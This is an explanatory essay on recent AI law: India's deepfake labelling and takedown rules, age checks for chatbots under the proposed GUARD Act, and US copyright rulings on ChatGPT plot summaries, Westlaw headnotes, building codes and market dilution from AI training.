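India combines labels with fast removal. Amendments to its Information Technology Rules, which took effect on February 20, 2026, cover audio and visual material that is artificially created or altered with a computer, seems real, and shows a person or event in a way viewers are likely to take for genuine. The definition excludes plain text and routine good-faith edits, such as colour correction, compression and translation, if they don't distort the original.

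Services that let people create synthetic material must label it prominently and attach a lasting technical marker where feasible. Large social networks must also ask users to declare whether a post is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic posts. The government's October 2025 draft would have required labels to cover at least 10% of an image. The final version dropped that minimum, so labels can obscure less of the pictures people publish.

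A platform that checks declarations has the same difficulty as one that looks for bots. Genuine photographs vastly outnumber fakes on most social networks, so even a good detector could label many real ones "synthetic". A wrong label does little damage on a holiday photo, but on a real video of police beating a protester, it could persuade viewers that the beating never happened. This is a prediction based on arithmetic, and the number of wrong labels would depend on detectors' error rates, which platforms rarely publish.

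Under the amendments, platforms must also remove unlawful material within three hours of a court order or government notice, down from 36. They must remove intimate images within two hours of a complaint, down from 24. The government's reason is that a fake can reach millions of people within hours. This is a strong argument for short deadlines on intimate images and on fakes that might start a riot.

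But the three-hour deadline covers any material that the authorities say is unlawful, whether or not it was made with AI, including a hand-drawn cartoon or a typed joke about a minister. Although the government presented the change as a response to deepfakes, it has also shortened the time platforms have to consider orders against ordinary speech. Three hours is barely enough for a platform's lawyers to read an order, let alone contest it, and a platform that misses the deadline risks losing its safe harbour from liability for what users post.

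The rules contain no general exception for satire. Their effect on it is hard to measure, because Indian authorities could block online content long before 2026 and often keep their blocking orders confidential. Someone whose satirical post is removed may not know which power the government used, or whether the platform would have refused to remove the post given another day. Comparing the number of orders against satirists before and after the rules took effect would help, but the government or the platforms would have to publish the orders.

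### Why age checks reach adults

Laws about chatbots and children respond to some terrible cases. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, and parents of other teenagers have brought similar lawsuits. A bot that is available all night, agrees with almost everything and plays a lover could plausibly harm a vulnerable child in ways that an ordinary website can't.

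In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. The bill would bar minors from AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate friendship, romance or therapy. It would also require chatbots to disclose regularly that they aren't human, and create criminal penalties for companies that knowingly or recklessly offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct or encourage suicide.

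To enforce the ban, the bill as introduced would require every chatbot user to have an account and verify their age with a government ID or another reliable method. Typing in a birth date wouldn't be enough. The ban on minors covers only AI companions, but the age check would apply to AI chatbots in general, which the bill defined broadly, so an adult might have to prove their age to get help with a spreadsheet.

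A company has to check adults as well as minors, because it can't tell them apart until it has checked. If 10% of a chatbot's users are under 18, 90% of the people it checks are adults. Some companies use software to estimate ages from how people use the service and ask for proof only in doubtful cases. This reduces the number of documents they collect, but the software still mistakes some adults for minors. If 10% of users are minors and the software is right 95% of the time about both groups, nearly a third of the users it flags as minors would be adults.

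Companies have already started restricting minors and checking ages without the GUARD Act. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. Adults whom the system wrongly treats as teenagers can restore full access by verifying their age, for example with a selfie. These changes followed lawsuits and political pressure, which can lead companies to check adults' ages even before a legislature requires it.

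Showing ID to use a chatbot carries a different privacy risk from showing it at a bar. People ask chatbots about symptoms, debts, affairs and legal trouble, often because they don't want to ask anyone they know. If the same company holds their ID, a breach or a subpoena could connect their questions to their names. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed a contractor's systems and may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age.

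The law could instead impose duties only when a company knows that a user is a minor. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, takes roughly this approach for companion chatbots. It requires extra protections for known minors, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, but it doesn't require everyone to show ID. Companies may avoid learning users' ages to escape these duties. Extending the duties to companies that ignore clear signs, such as a user mentioning being in eighth grade, would partly address this without checking everyone's age.

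It isn't clear whether the First Amendment would allow the GUARD Act's age checks. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld age checks for sexual material that minors have no right to see, but most of what a general chatbot produces is lawful for a 15-year-old to read. The bill's defenders could answer that the checks regulate access to companion bots as a product with dangerous features. That argument is more persuasive for a bot that simulates a girlfriend than for one that helps with homework.

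### Which checks reveal the least

Age checks differ a great deal in how much they tell the chatbot company.

| Method | What the company learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading a government ID | Name, birth date, photograph and often an address | A breach exposes all of it, and some adults have no ID |
| Payment card | Name and card details | Teenagers can borrow a card |
| Face scan | An image of the face, or just an estimated age if the phone does the work | Poor at telling 17 from 19 |
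| Prediction from behaviour | Nothing new, but the company has to analyse how people use the service | Adults it gets wrong must prove their age some other way |
| Age bracket sent by the phone | Only the bracket | Whoever set up the phone may have lied |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only that the user is over a certain age | Someone must first issue a digital credential |

Face scans estimate age imprecisely. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, even good software was wrong by about three years on average. Services often allow for this by setting the threshold well above 18, which catches more teenagers but also makes many people in their early twenties show ID.

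A zero-knowledge proof offers the best combination of privacy and reliability for age checks. A trusted body, such as a government agency, checks a person's documents once and puts a signed credential on their phone. When a chatbot company requires proof of age, the phone sends a mathematical proof that the birth date on the credential is early enough, without revealing the date or the person's name. In a well-designed system, the company can't connect one visit with another, and the agency doesn't learn which services the person uses. People without documents or a suitable phone would still need another way to prove their age.

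An age bracket supplied by a phone reveals almost as little and is much simpler. From 2027, California will require operating systems to provide one based on the age someone enters when setting up a device. The EFF opposes this framework and warned in July 2026 that age-gating could in practice bring more ID checks, biometric scanning and barriers to lawful speech. It dropped its opposition to a bill amending the law after legislators exempted open-source operating systems and abandoned a plan to extend the framework to browsers and websites.

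A zero-knowledge proof could probably satisfy the GUARD Act as introduced, because someone has checked the user's documents. The phone's age bracket probably couldn't, because nobody has verified the age it is based on. A legislature therefore has to choose between certainty, which requires someone to inspect every adult's documents, and the phone's bracket, which will let some children through.

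## When a summary counts as a copy

Most of the rules on bots, labels and age checks name the technology or service they cover, but in copyright cases judges apply the same test to a chatbot's summary as to a person's. Judge Sidney Stein's October 2025 decision to let authors sue over ChatGPT's summaries therefore matters to anyone who writes about plots. He may not have changed the law, though, because rights holders had already won two similar cases against people.

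### How courts compare two stories

To win a copyright case, an author must own the copyright and prove that the defendant actually copied the book and that the two works are substantially similar. "Actually copied" only means that the defendant drew on the book. Anyone who summarises a novel after reading it has done that, so the dispute is usually about substantial similarity.

Federal courts in New York, where the authors sued, have two main versions of the test. Under the "ordinary observer" test, judges ask whether an average person would overlook the differences between the works and conclude that one copied the other, according to Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY*. This test is too crude for most novels, which mix the author's inventions with material nobody owns, such as stock characters and scenes that any story in the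 genre would contain. For these works, judges use a stricter "more discerning observer" test, in which they ignore the unprotected material and compare only what is left.

Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026) describes Judge Colleen McMahon's ruling in a fantasy romance case. A writer with an unpublished novel sued over the published *Crave* series and lost. The court compared the works' themes, settings, characters, plots, sequence, pace, and "total concept and feel". It considered expert testimony only to identify common tropes of the genre. In a vampire romance, for instance, a brooding hero would count for little because such heroes are common in the genre.

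The stricter test can help a novelist whose book resembles another one, but it does much less for someone who summarises a novel. Two vampire romances may share only tropes, which a judge would ignore. A plot summary consists largely of events that the novel's author invented, so a judge would ignore little of it.

The summary's level of detail matters more, because copyright protects expression and not ideas. Nobody owns the story of an honest nobleman who dies because of court politics. A summary gets closer to George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* if it adds that the nobleman is the king's chief adviser, that he discovers the queen's children are her brother's, and that the new king has him beheaded. With a few hundred more details like these, it becomes a retelling. Judges have never fixed the point where idea turns into expression, and Learned Hand wrote in *Nichols v. Universal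 Pictures* (1930) that nobody ever could.

### The ruling on *A Game of Thrones*

OpenAI had asked Stein to dismiss the authors' claim about ChatGPT's outputs. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether the claim can go ahead. OpenAI objected that the complaint didn't include any of the summaries, so the court couldn't compare them with the books. According to Loeb & Loeb, Stein considered examples the authors had submitted when they opposed the motion.

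He dealt with actual copying quickly. The authors had alleged that OpenAI had access to their books and that ChatGPT's outputs drew on them, which was enough for now.

He assessed substantial similarity in two outputs about Martin's work, a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. He wrote that a more discerning observer "could easily conclude" that the summary was substantially similar, because it conveyed the novel's tone and feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes". He thought a reasonable jury could find the sequel outline substantially similar too, as it used Martin's setting, plot and characters. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* reports that he said in a footnote that the ordinary observer test would have given the same result.

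Stein acknowledged that the outputs did not recount every plot twist, but he considered them attempts to abridge or condense the protected parts of the books. *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, points out that most of the authors' other examples were "significantly less detailed". Stein did not have to decide whether those were similar too, because the claim could proceed if a jury might find that some outputs infringed. He expressed no view on fair use.

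The judge only had to decide whether the claim was plausible, so the ruling does not find that OpenAI infringed anyone's copyright, or that summaries of novels generally do. Techdirt reported that the judge had ruled such summaries "very likely infringing", but that phrase is how the copyright scholar Matthew Sag described what the opinion suggests, and Sag added that fair use might protect them. Still, "could easily conclude" is strong language for a decision about plausibility.

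Mary Rasenberger, the chief executive of the Authors Guild, welcomed the ruling, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI Moves Forward*. Authors have a reasonable worry. A chatbot can summarise a book at any length, so a user can ask for 500 words, then 5,000, then an account of every scene. At some length, the summary would replace the book for at least some readers, and authors could do nothing about it if no summary could infringe.

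### Would Wikipedia fail the same test?

Sag's *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)* supports its warning about Wikipedia by comparing two summaries of *A Game of Thrones*. ChatGPT's is about 580 words and Wikipedia's about 800. Both cover the conflict between the Starks and the Lannisters, the incest between Cersei and Jaime, and the main events that set up the rest of the series.

The novel has 694 pages and 305,507 words, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). ChatGPT's summary has about one word for every 530 in the novel, and Wikipedia's has about one for every 380. Length alone doesn't decide similarity, but it is hard to see how a longer summary of the same main events could be less similar to the book.

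The two differ in that volunteers wrote the Wikipedia summary, it is free to read, and it appears beside information about the book's publication and reception. These differences matter only for fair use, not for substantial similarity, so Sag is right that Stein's reasoning on similarity covers both.

Stein's conclusion depended on how much of the plot, setting and characters the summary reproduced, and he left the less detailed outputs undecided. Sag therefore goes too far when he writes that the opinion suggests "any kind of summary or analysis" of fiction is presumptively infringing. A review that describes the opening situation and then discusses the prose takes much less from a novel. If Stein is right, the risk falls mainly on people who tell the whole story, such as Wikipedia editors and fans who recap every chapter. His reasoning about the sequel outline would also apply to the sequel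 outlines that fans write.

All this is still a prediction. There appear to be no reports of a rights holder using the ruling against a human summariser.

### The older cases against people

Stein relied on two cases that human authors had lost. The first was *Twin Peaks Productions, Inc. v. Publications International, Ltd.* (1993), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind him. It concerned *Welcome to Twin Peaks*, a 128-page guide to the first eight episodes of the television series. The guide had chapters on the actors, the music and the show's creators, but it spent 46 pages retelling the plots, with every twist in its original order. The publisher also conceded that it had copied 89 lines of dialogue.

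The dialogue alone was enough to show substantial similarity. The judges added that they had "little doubt" that the retelling of the plot would also have been enough. That comment supports Stein because it means a summary can infringe without borrowing any of the author's sentences. But the judges were discussing an extremely detailed summary. They quoted several paragraphs about the first episode, which made up less than half of the guide's account of that episode.

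In *Penguin Random House LLC v. Colting* (Southern District of New York, 2017), publishers and literary estates sued over KinderGuides, a series of illustrated children's versions of famous novels. The four guides at issue included those to *Breakfast at Tiffany's* and *The Old Man and the Sea*. Each guide summarized the story over a few dozen pages, then added a few pages of quiz questions, analysis and other material. The summaries kept small details from the novels, such as the wording of Holly Golightly's business card and the 84 days that Santiago goes without catching a fish. Judge Jed Rakoff thought the similarity so obvious that he needed no special test to establish it.

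In 1911, by contrast, a federal court in New York refused to stop publication of *Opera Stories*, which contained very brief summaries of two copyrighted operas. The court thought the summaries gave only a "vague, fragmentary and superficial idea" of the plot and characters. The Second Circuit discussed that decision in *Twin Peaks* without criticising it.

| Work | Length and detail | Result |
|---|---|---|
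| *Opera Stories* | Very brief summaries of two operas | Court refused to stop publication |
| *Welcome to Twin Peaks* | 46 pages of plot for eight episodes, and 89 lines of dialogue | Substantially similar and not fair use |
| KinderGuides | A few dozen illustrated pages for each novel | Substantially similar and not fair use |
| ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* | About 580 words for a 694-page novel | A jury could find it substantially similar; fair use undecided |
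| Wikipedia's summary of the same novel | About 800 words | No known lawsuit |

Stein described the ChatGPT outputs as "conceptually similar" to the summaries in *Twin Peaks* and *Colting*, though "admittedly less detailed". Sag calls this a bit of an understatement in the passage that Techdirt quotes. Every year he asks his students why the KinderGuides infringed when Wikipedia's summaries of the same novels probably wouldn't. He now says he might have to reconsider the question.

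The principle behind Stein's ruling predates ChatGPT. English and early American judges treated a genuine abridgment as fair use, but that had changed by the early twentieth century. The current Copyright Act gives authors control over abridgments of their work, so a person who condensed a novel without permission was already at legal risk.

Stein's decision goes from a 46-page summary to one of 580 words, a big step that neither of the older cases required. If other judges follow Stein, many more people will have to rely on fair use, even though the test's name and wording haven't changed. Techdirt suspects that judges are making such decisions because they dislike AI. Stein's stated reasons don't depend on a machine having written the summary, so this suspicion would be hard to confirm unless a judge heard a similar case about a summary written by a person.

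### Why news is different

Earlier in 2025, in *New York Times v. Microsoft*, Stein had found that ChatGPT's summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the originals. OpenAI argued that the summaries of novels were no different, but Stein disagreed. According to IPWatchdog, he explained that the news summaries had repeated only unprotected elements, such as facts, and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

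If a newspaper reveals that a mayor took a bribe in a car park, anyone can repeat who paid it, when and how much, because the reporter discovered those facts rather than creating them. If a novelist makes up the mayor, the bribe and the car park, those details are part of her creative work, and a person who retells enough of them may infringe her copyright.

The makers of the KinderGuides tried to get around this distinction by arguing that the events in a novel are "fictional facts", which anyone should be free to report. Rakoff dismissed this as sophistry, because copyright protects characters and events that come from an author's imagination.

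Stein's point about style and length is less convincing as a way to distinguish the two kinds of summary. A 580-word summary of a 694-page novel also differs from the original in length, and probably in style and sentence structure. The distinction between fact and invention must therefore explain most of the difference in outcome.

People can therefore summarise a biography much more freely than a novel, even if the biographer spent years finding the facts. This may seem unfair to the biographer, but letting people own facts would be worse. The first newspaper to report a story could stop everyone else from discussing it.

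The news case is also continuing. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), OpenAI argued in September that copyright does not protect reported facts and cited studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not replace the *New York Times*' work. The newspaper argued that OpenAI and Microsoft had copied its articles at scale to build commercial substitutes.

### The September 2026 motions

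In early September 2026, both sides in the authors' case asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. OpenAI's motion is mainly about whether it could use the books to train its models, but it also covers summaries.

OpenAI describes the summaries as short, high-level "factual recitations of the plot and main characters". It compares them to the free ones on Wikipedia and Goodreads, which it says the authors have not objected to. Martin's own website links to sites with chapter-by-chapter summaries of some of his books. The company also thinks it implausible that anyone who wanted to read Jonathan Franzen's 576-page novel *The Corrections* would settle for a short summary.

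These are good arguments that the summaries don't reduce sales, but weaker arguments that they don't infringe. Calling an invented plot "factual" is close to the argument about "fictional facts" that Rakoff rejected. And an author who tolerates summaries by fans doesn't necessarily lose the right to object to a company's. When the makers of the KinderGuides pointed out that the estates had never published children's versions of the novels and seemed to have no plans to, Rakoff replied that Congress had not created a "use-it-or-lose-it" rule for copyright.

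Martin's apparent tolerance is encouraging for people who summarise his books, but he could change his mind, and other rights holders are stricter. The managers of Hemingway's estate rejected all requests to make a children's version of *The Old Man and the Sea*.

The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) seeks a ruling from Stein that OpenAI infringed the authors' copyrights by downloading pirated books, training on them and distributing copies. It does not seek a ruling on summaries. The authors' closest answer to OpenAI's point about free summaries is that the company copied the books to extract "the plot, prose, and other protected elements" for a machine that produces competing works. They add that a judge has to consider what would happen to the market if everyone did what OpenAI did.

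That second argument could apply to summaries, because large numbers of very detailed ones might well hurt sales. But short summaries of popular novels are already widely available, and the authors still sell many books. Their memorandum does not explain why a ChatGPT summary would do more damage than a Wikipedia entry of about the same length.

Stein appears not to have ruled on either motion yet. When he does, he may say little about summaries. OpenAI told him in a footnote that he can find its training to be fair use without deciding whether any particular output infringes. If the company wins because training a model is a new and different use of a book, people who write summaries will gain nothing, since they aren't training models. They would benefit much more from a finding that a short summary does not replace a novel, because their summaries don't replace novels either.

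### What fair use offers a human summariser

Fair use probably protects most of the plot summaries that people write. The Second Circuit recognised in *Twin Peaks* that critics, teachers and reporters usually have to describe a plot at least briefly before they can comment usefully on it. It added that commentary on a soap opera in *Soap Opera Digest* is as eligible for fair use as an essay in the *New York Review of Books*. The guide lost because it recounted far more of the plot than its commentary needed. Rakoff likewise held that two pages of analysis did not justify a few dozen pages of story.

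Wikipedia's entry on *A Game of Thrones* would do much better. Its purpose is educational and nonprofit, and the plot summary helps readers follow the rest of the article. The novel's highly creative nature would count against Wikipedia. The amount copied is harder to judge, since the summary is tiny compared with the book but covers the whole story.

Wikipedia would have a strong argument that its summary doesn't harm the market for the original. The judges in *Twin Peaks* worried that someone who had missed an episode might read the guide instead of renting the videotape, and they noted that the show's producers had already licensed two books of their own. Even so, they called the effect on the market "a fairly close question". If the question was close for 46 pages of plot, Wikipedia should have a much easier case with 800 words about a long novel.

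But a person who relies on fair use usually can't prove it early in a case, because courts generally leave it until summary judgment. In the authors' case, the motions on fair use came more than ten months after the ruling on similarity. If a judge decides at the outset that a summary is not similar enough to infringe, the lawsuit can end before either side has to hand over documents or give testimony. If judges find that short summaries may be substantially similar, human summarisers will lose one of the cheapest ways to end a lawsuit.

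Losing a lawsuit over a summary can cost far more than the summary earned. The trial court in *Twin Peaks* awarded nearly $280,000 in damages and legal fees, although the appeals court told it to reconsider the fees. The publisher owed $120,000 of this in statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of financial loss, but its profits from the guide were only about $52,000. Scott Knickelbine, who wrote the guide, had to give up the $3,000 he had made from it. The publisher's lawyer testified that he had reviewed the manuscript and believed it was fair use, but the trial court found that the publisher had infringed wilfully.

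Statutory damages apply to each work infringed, and the usual minimum is now $750. A hobbyist who lost a case over summaries of 200 novels could therefore owe at least $150,000, even if their website had never made money.

Such a lawsuit seems unlikely, because publishers have little to gain from suing fans who help publicise their books. A small company that sells study guides is a more plausible target, because it has some money to pay damages and a publisher may want to sell or license study guides of its own.

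## Originality, competition and fair use after the AI training cases

A person who writes a short summary can own the copyright in it, and can also be sued over it. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held that copyright protects 2,243 short summaries of points of law. A start-up, Ross Intelligence, had used them to train an AI search engine. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) calls the ruling the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training is fair use. Trial judges in California have disagreed about a newer theory that copying can be unfair because it leads to too many competing works, even if those works copy nothing that anyone owns. Both doctrines could also affect people who copy or paraphrase without using AI.

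### How Ross used Westlaw's headnotes

Nobody owns the text of a US court opinion. Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters, adds headnotes above opinions. Each headnote briefly states a point of law and links to the passage it describes. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) explains that Westlaw's editors keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible, include only essential facts and generally follow the court's language, but the headnote must make sense to someone who hasn't read the opinion.

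The trial court's 2025 opinion, from the District of Delaware, gives an example about originality. The Supreme Court wrote in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that an original work is one that its author created independently rather than copied, and that "possesses at least some minimal degree of creativity". Westlaw's headnote drops the remark about copying and shortens the ending to "has some minimal degree of creativity". The headnote is a little easier to read, but most of its words are still the Supreme Court's.

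Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross so that lawyers could ask a question in plain English and get back relevant passages from court opinions. To train the system, Ross paid a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". LegalEase's writers often wrote the question by rewording a headnote. For the *Feist* headnote, they only had to change "originality means" to "does originality mean". The "great" answer was usually the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so the system learned from the choice of passage by Westlaw's editors as well as their wording.

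The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the memos with the headnotes and the opinions. For 2,243 headnotes, the memo's question was so close to the headnote and so unlike the opinion that he thought no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Ross didn't dispute this on appeal, but argued that nobody could own the headnotes and that its use of them was fair.

### Originality and merger

Copyright requires very little creativity. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the Third Circuit found enough creativity in the editors' choices about which point of law to cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to describe the point accurately and briefly.

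Bibas had gone further. The ABA Journal reports that he thought even a headnote quoting a court word for word could be original, and that he compared an editor to a sculptor, who creates something by choosing what to cut away. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the Third Circuit left that question open because none of the 2,243 headnotes was a word-for-word quotation. This limit is important for anyone who writes about the law, because under Bibas's view, a blogger who quoted the key sentence of a ruling might have to worry that a Westlaw editor had picked the same sentence first.

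Ross also relied on merger, the rule that copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways. There are few ways to write that a tenant has 30 days to appeal, so if the first person to publish that sentence owned it, they would in effect own the fact. Bibas rejected the defence because there are many ways to express a point of law. The Third Circuit upheld his ruling, so the merger defence also failed for these headnotes.

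Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work to be widely available to read and reuse, objects to this reasoning. Its *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) called it "near impossible" to find creativity in any individual headnote and argued that Bibas had misunderstood merger. After the appeal, in the subtitle of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the nonprofit again accused the court of getting merger wrong. A group of legal technology firms had made similar arguments for Ross in the *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025).

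Almost any sentence can be reworded, so a merger rule that applies only when no other wording exists would protect hardly anyone. Legal writers also have less freedom than most, because a small change in wording, such as replacing "reckless" with "careless", can change the rule they are describing. This objection is convincing for a headnote that states a single rule, like the one from *Feist*. It is weaker for a headnote that fits the facts, the dispute and the result into 800 characters, since two good editors would probably write it quite differently.

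### What the ruling could mean for people who paraphrase

Suppose a volunteer at a housing charity reads a ruling on Westlaw and writes on the charity's website that tenants may withhold rent if their landlord ignores a broken boiler. A headnote happens to use nearly the same words. If she worked only from the opinion, she has not infringed, because copyright does not forbid writing the same sentence independently. But she might have to prove that she did, which could be hard because the headnote was on her screen, directly above the opinion.

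Bibas inferred copying from text that closely resembled the headnote but not the opinion. A cautious volunteer therefore has some reason to repeat the opinion's wording instead of explaining it in plainer words, although the explanation would help her readers more. Law students who share revision notes and journalists who report on courts could face the same problem.

This is a prediction, and there appear to be no reports of Thomson Reuters using the ruling against anyone like this. The charity would also have a much better fair use argument than Ross, because a page of free advice for tenants does not replace a legal research service. The low standard for originality also helps small writers. If a commercial publisher copied the volunteer's explanations into a paid guide, the charity could use the same reasoning against it.

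The Supreme Court accepted in *Callaghan v. Myers* (1888) that the private publisher of a set of law reports could own the headnotes in them, so lawyers and students have lived with privately owned headnotes for well over a century. The American National Standards Institute (2025), which supported Thomson Reuters, argued that the courts have long allowed copyright in private writing about the law. In 2020 the Supreme Court denied protection to annotations of Georgia's laws, but those belonged to the legislature. *Ross* adds a modern appellate ruling, made without a jury, that very short and closely derivative headnotes qualify for copyright.

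### Why Ross's use was not fair

Ross argued that it had used the headnotes for a new purpose. Westlaw shows them to lawyers, whereas Ross used them only in training and showed its customers passages from public court opinions instead. The Third Circuit accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference. But both companies ultimately used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the court considered Ross's use "minimally transformative" at best.

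This distinguished Ross from Google Books, which had copied whole libraries to build a search tool. Searching for a phrase in a book is different from reading the book, and the tool could help sell copies. Ross also cited *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which a games company had to copy Sega's code to learn how to make its own games work on Sega's console. Brinsa quotes the court's reply that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Ross already had about ten million free court opinions from which LegalEase could have written its questions, and used the headnotes because they were quicker.

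The second fair use factor, the nature of the original work, slightly favoured Ross because the headnotes were published and mostly factual. On the third factor, the amount used, Ross said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,000, many more than the 2,243 in the ruling. The court treated each headnote as a complete work and thought Ross had taken more than it needed, because it didn't need any of them.

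The fourth factor, the effect on the market, went clearly against Ross. Its advertisements compared its service with Westlaw, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched. The court mentioned in a footnote that Ross employees had tried to get into Westlaw under false pretences, one by posing as a solo practitioner.

These facts support Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves's description of the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". A textbook author who rewrote a rival's case summaries to save time, then sold the book to the rival's customers, would probably lose too, and the argument doesn't obviously change when the product is a search engine.

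But the old principles were evidently not easy to apply. In 2023 Bibas decided that a jury needed to consider both originality and fair use. He postponed the trial two days before it was due to start, and in 2025 he reversed himself on nearly every issue, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. If an experienced judge can reach opposite conclusions in the same lawsuit, a writer can't rely much on a settled rule to judge whether her own copying is fair.

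Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Even if the decision stands, it does not settle whether training a chatbot is fair use, because Ross's product did not generate text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect the decision's reasoning to be tested in chatbot cases very soon.

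### Why a website could copy whole building codes

Five months earlier, the same court had favoured a company that copied far more. ASTM International, a nonprofit, writes and sells technical standards. Governments often make these standards part of the law, for example by requiring builders to follow one on fire resistance. ASTM sued UpCodes, a start-up that posts the standards online for free.

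On April 7, 2026, the Third Circuit refused to make UpCodes take down ASTM's building standards during the lawsuit. The court found that posting them was likely fair use but did not make a final decision, according to LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit* (2026) reports that the court considered the public's interest in reading the law and thought the effect on ASTM's sales was probably limited. UpCodes posts only the versions that governments have adopted, which are usually not the latest, as Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* notes. Builders who want the newest standard still have a reason to buy it from ASTM.

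Ross's lawyer told the judges in June that this decision required them to rule for Ross, according to a transcript filed with the Third Circuit (2026). Both companies were helping people find the law, but Ross's customers didn't need Westlaw's wording, because the law was in the opinions. A builder who has to comply with a standard does need its exact text, since relying on a paraphrase could get him fined.

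The two decisions are fairly reassuring for people who publish legal information. Someone who posts the exact text of a binding rule has a strong defence, even if a private body wrote the rule and the website is a business. The D.C. Circuit had already protected Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that posts such rules, in a case described in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*. The defence is much weaker for someone who copies a private explanation of a rule when they could have written their own.

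### The theory of market dilution

Ross wanted to draw Westlaw's customers to its own service, and courts have always considered that kind of harm under the fourth factor. Market dilution is less direct. For example, a company might copy thousands of romance novels to train a model, which people then use to write new romances that don't copy anyone's plot or prose. Readers buy some of these instead of the novels in the training data.

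Suppose readers buy 1 million romances a year, spread evenly over 10,000 titles, so that each sells 100 copies. If AI adds 90,000 titles and total sales stay the same, average sales fall to 10 copies per title. These figures are invented, and real readers don't choose evenly, so famous novelists would lose much less than unknown ones. But a new author could lose most of her income without being able to point to any book that copied hers.

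The US Copyright Office endorsed the theory in a May 2025 report on AI training, while admitting that this was "uncharted territory". The Office saw no reason to limit the fourth factor to the effect of close copies. It also worried about royalty pools, because a streaming service that divides a fixed sum among all the songs played will pay human musicians less if listeners play more AI songs.

Two federal judges in San Francisco took opposite views the following month. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, though keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The authors had argued that Claude would produce a large number of competing books. Alsup replied that they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works, and that copyright law does not protect authors from that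 kind of competition.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called this comparison inapt. He said that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He expected authors to win many cases on the basis of dilution. He thought dilution would do little harm to Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson but could hurt sales of less well-known biographies, and so discourage people from writing more.

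Chhabria still ruled for Meta, because the thirteen authors had offered no meaningful evidence that its Llama models were diluting the market for their books. Meta had submitted an expert analysis that found no effect on the books' sales. His discussion of dilution is therefore advice to future plaintiffs. Neither his opinion nor Alsup's binds other judges, and the parties in Alsup's case settled before an appeals court could review his ruling.

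The Third Circuit gave the dilution theory no clear support in 2026. Ross's search engine did not write headnotes, so it could not flood the market with new ones, and the court could rely on ordinary competition between two research services. The next important test may be Judge Stein's ruling on fair use in the authors' case against OpenAI. No appeals court appears to have decided whether dilution counts against fair use.

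### Could dilution be used against people?

Most writers would be safe from a dilution claim, whatever the courts decide. A novelist who reads 300 thrillers and then writes her own has not copied them in the legal sense, so she doesn't need fair use. The same is true of the schoolchildren in Alsup's analogy, which leaves out the copies that Anthropic had to make before it could train a model.

Some people make copies to learn from them. A teacher photocopies ten short stories for a writing workshop, a screenwriter keeps a folder of downloaded scripts, or a novelist scans the thrillers she owns to search them and study their pacing. All of them hope to produce new work that will compete with what they copied. At present they can answer that this competition is harmless because their own stories take nothing protected, but that answer fails if market dilution counts as harm.

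Chhabria's reasoning suggests a limit based on scale, since one workshop can't flood a market. But judges also have to ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. If 2,000 teachers each taught 25 students a year, and one student in ten later published a novel, the workshops would produce 5,000 competing novels a year. A judge would need to explain why those novels are acceptable but 5,000 from a chatbot are not.

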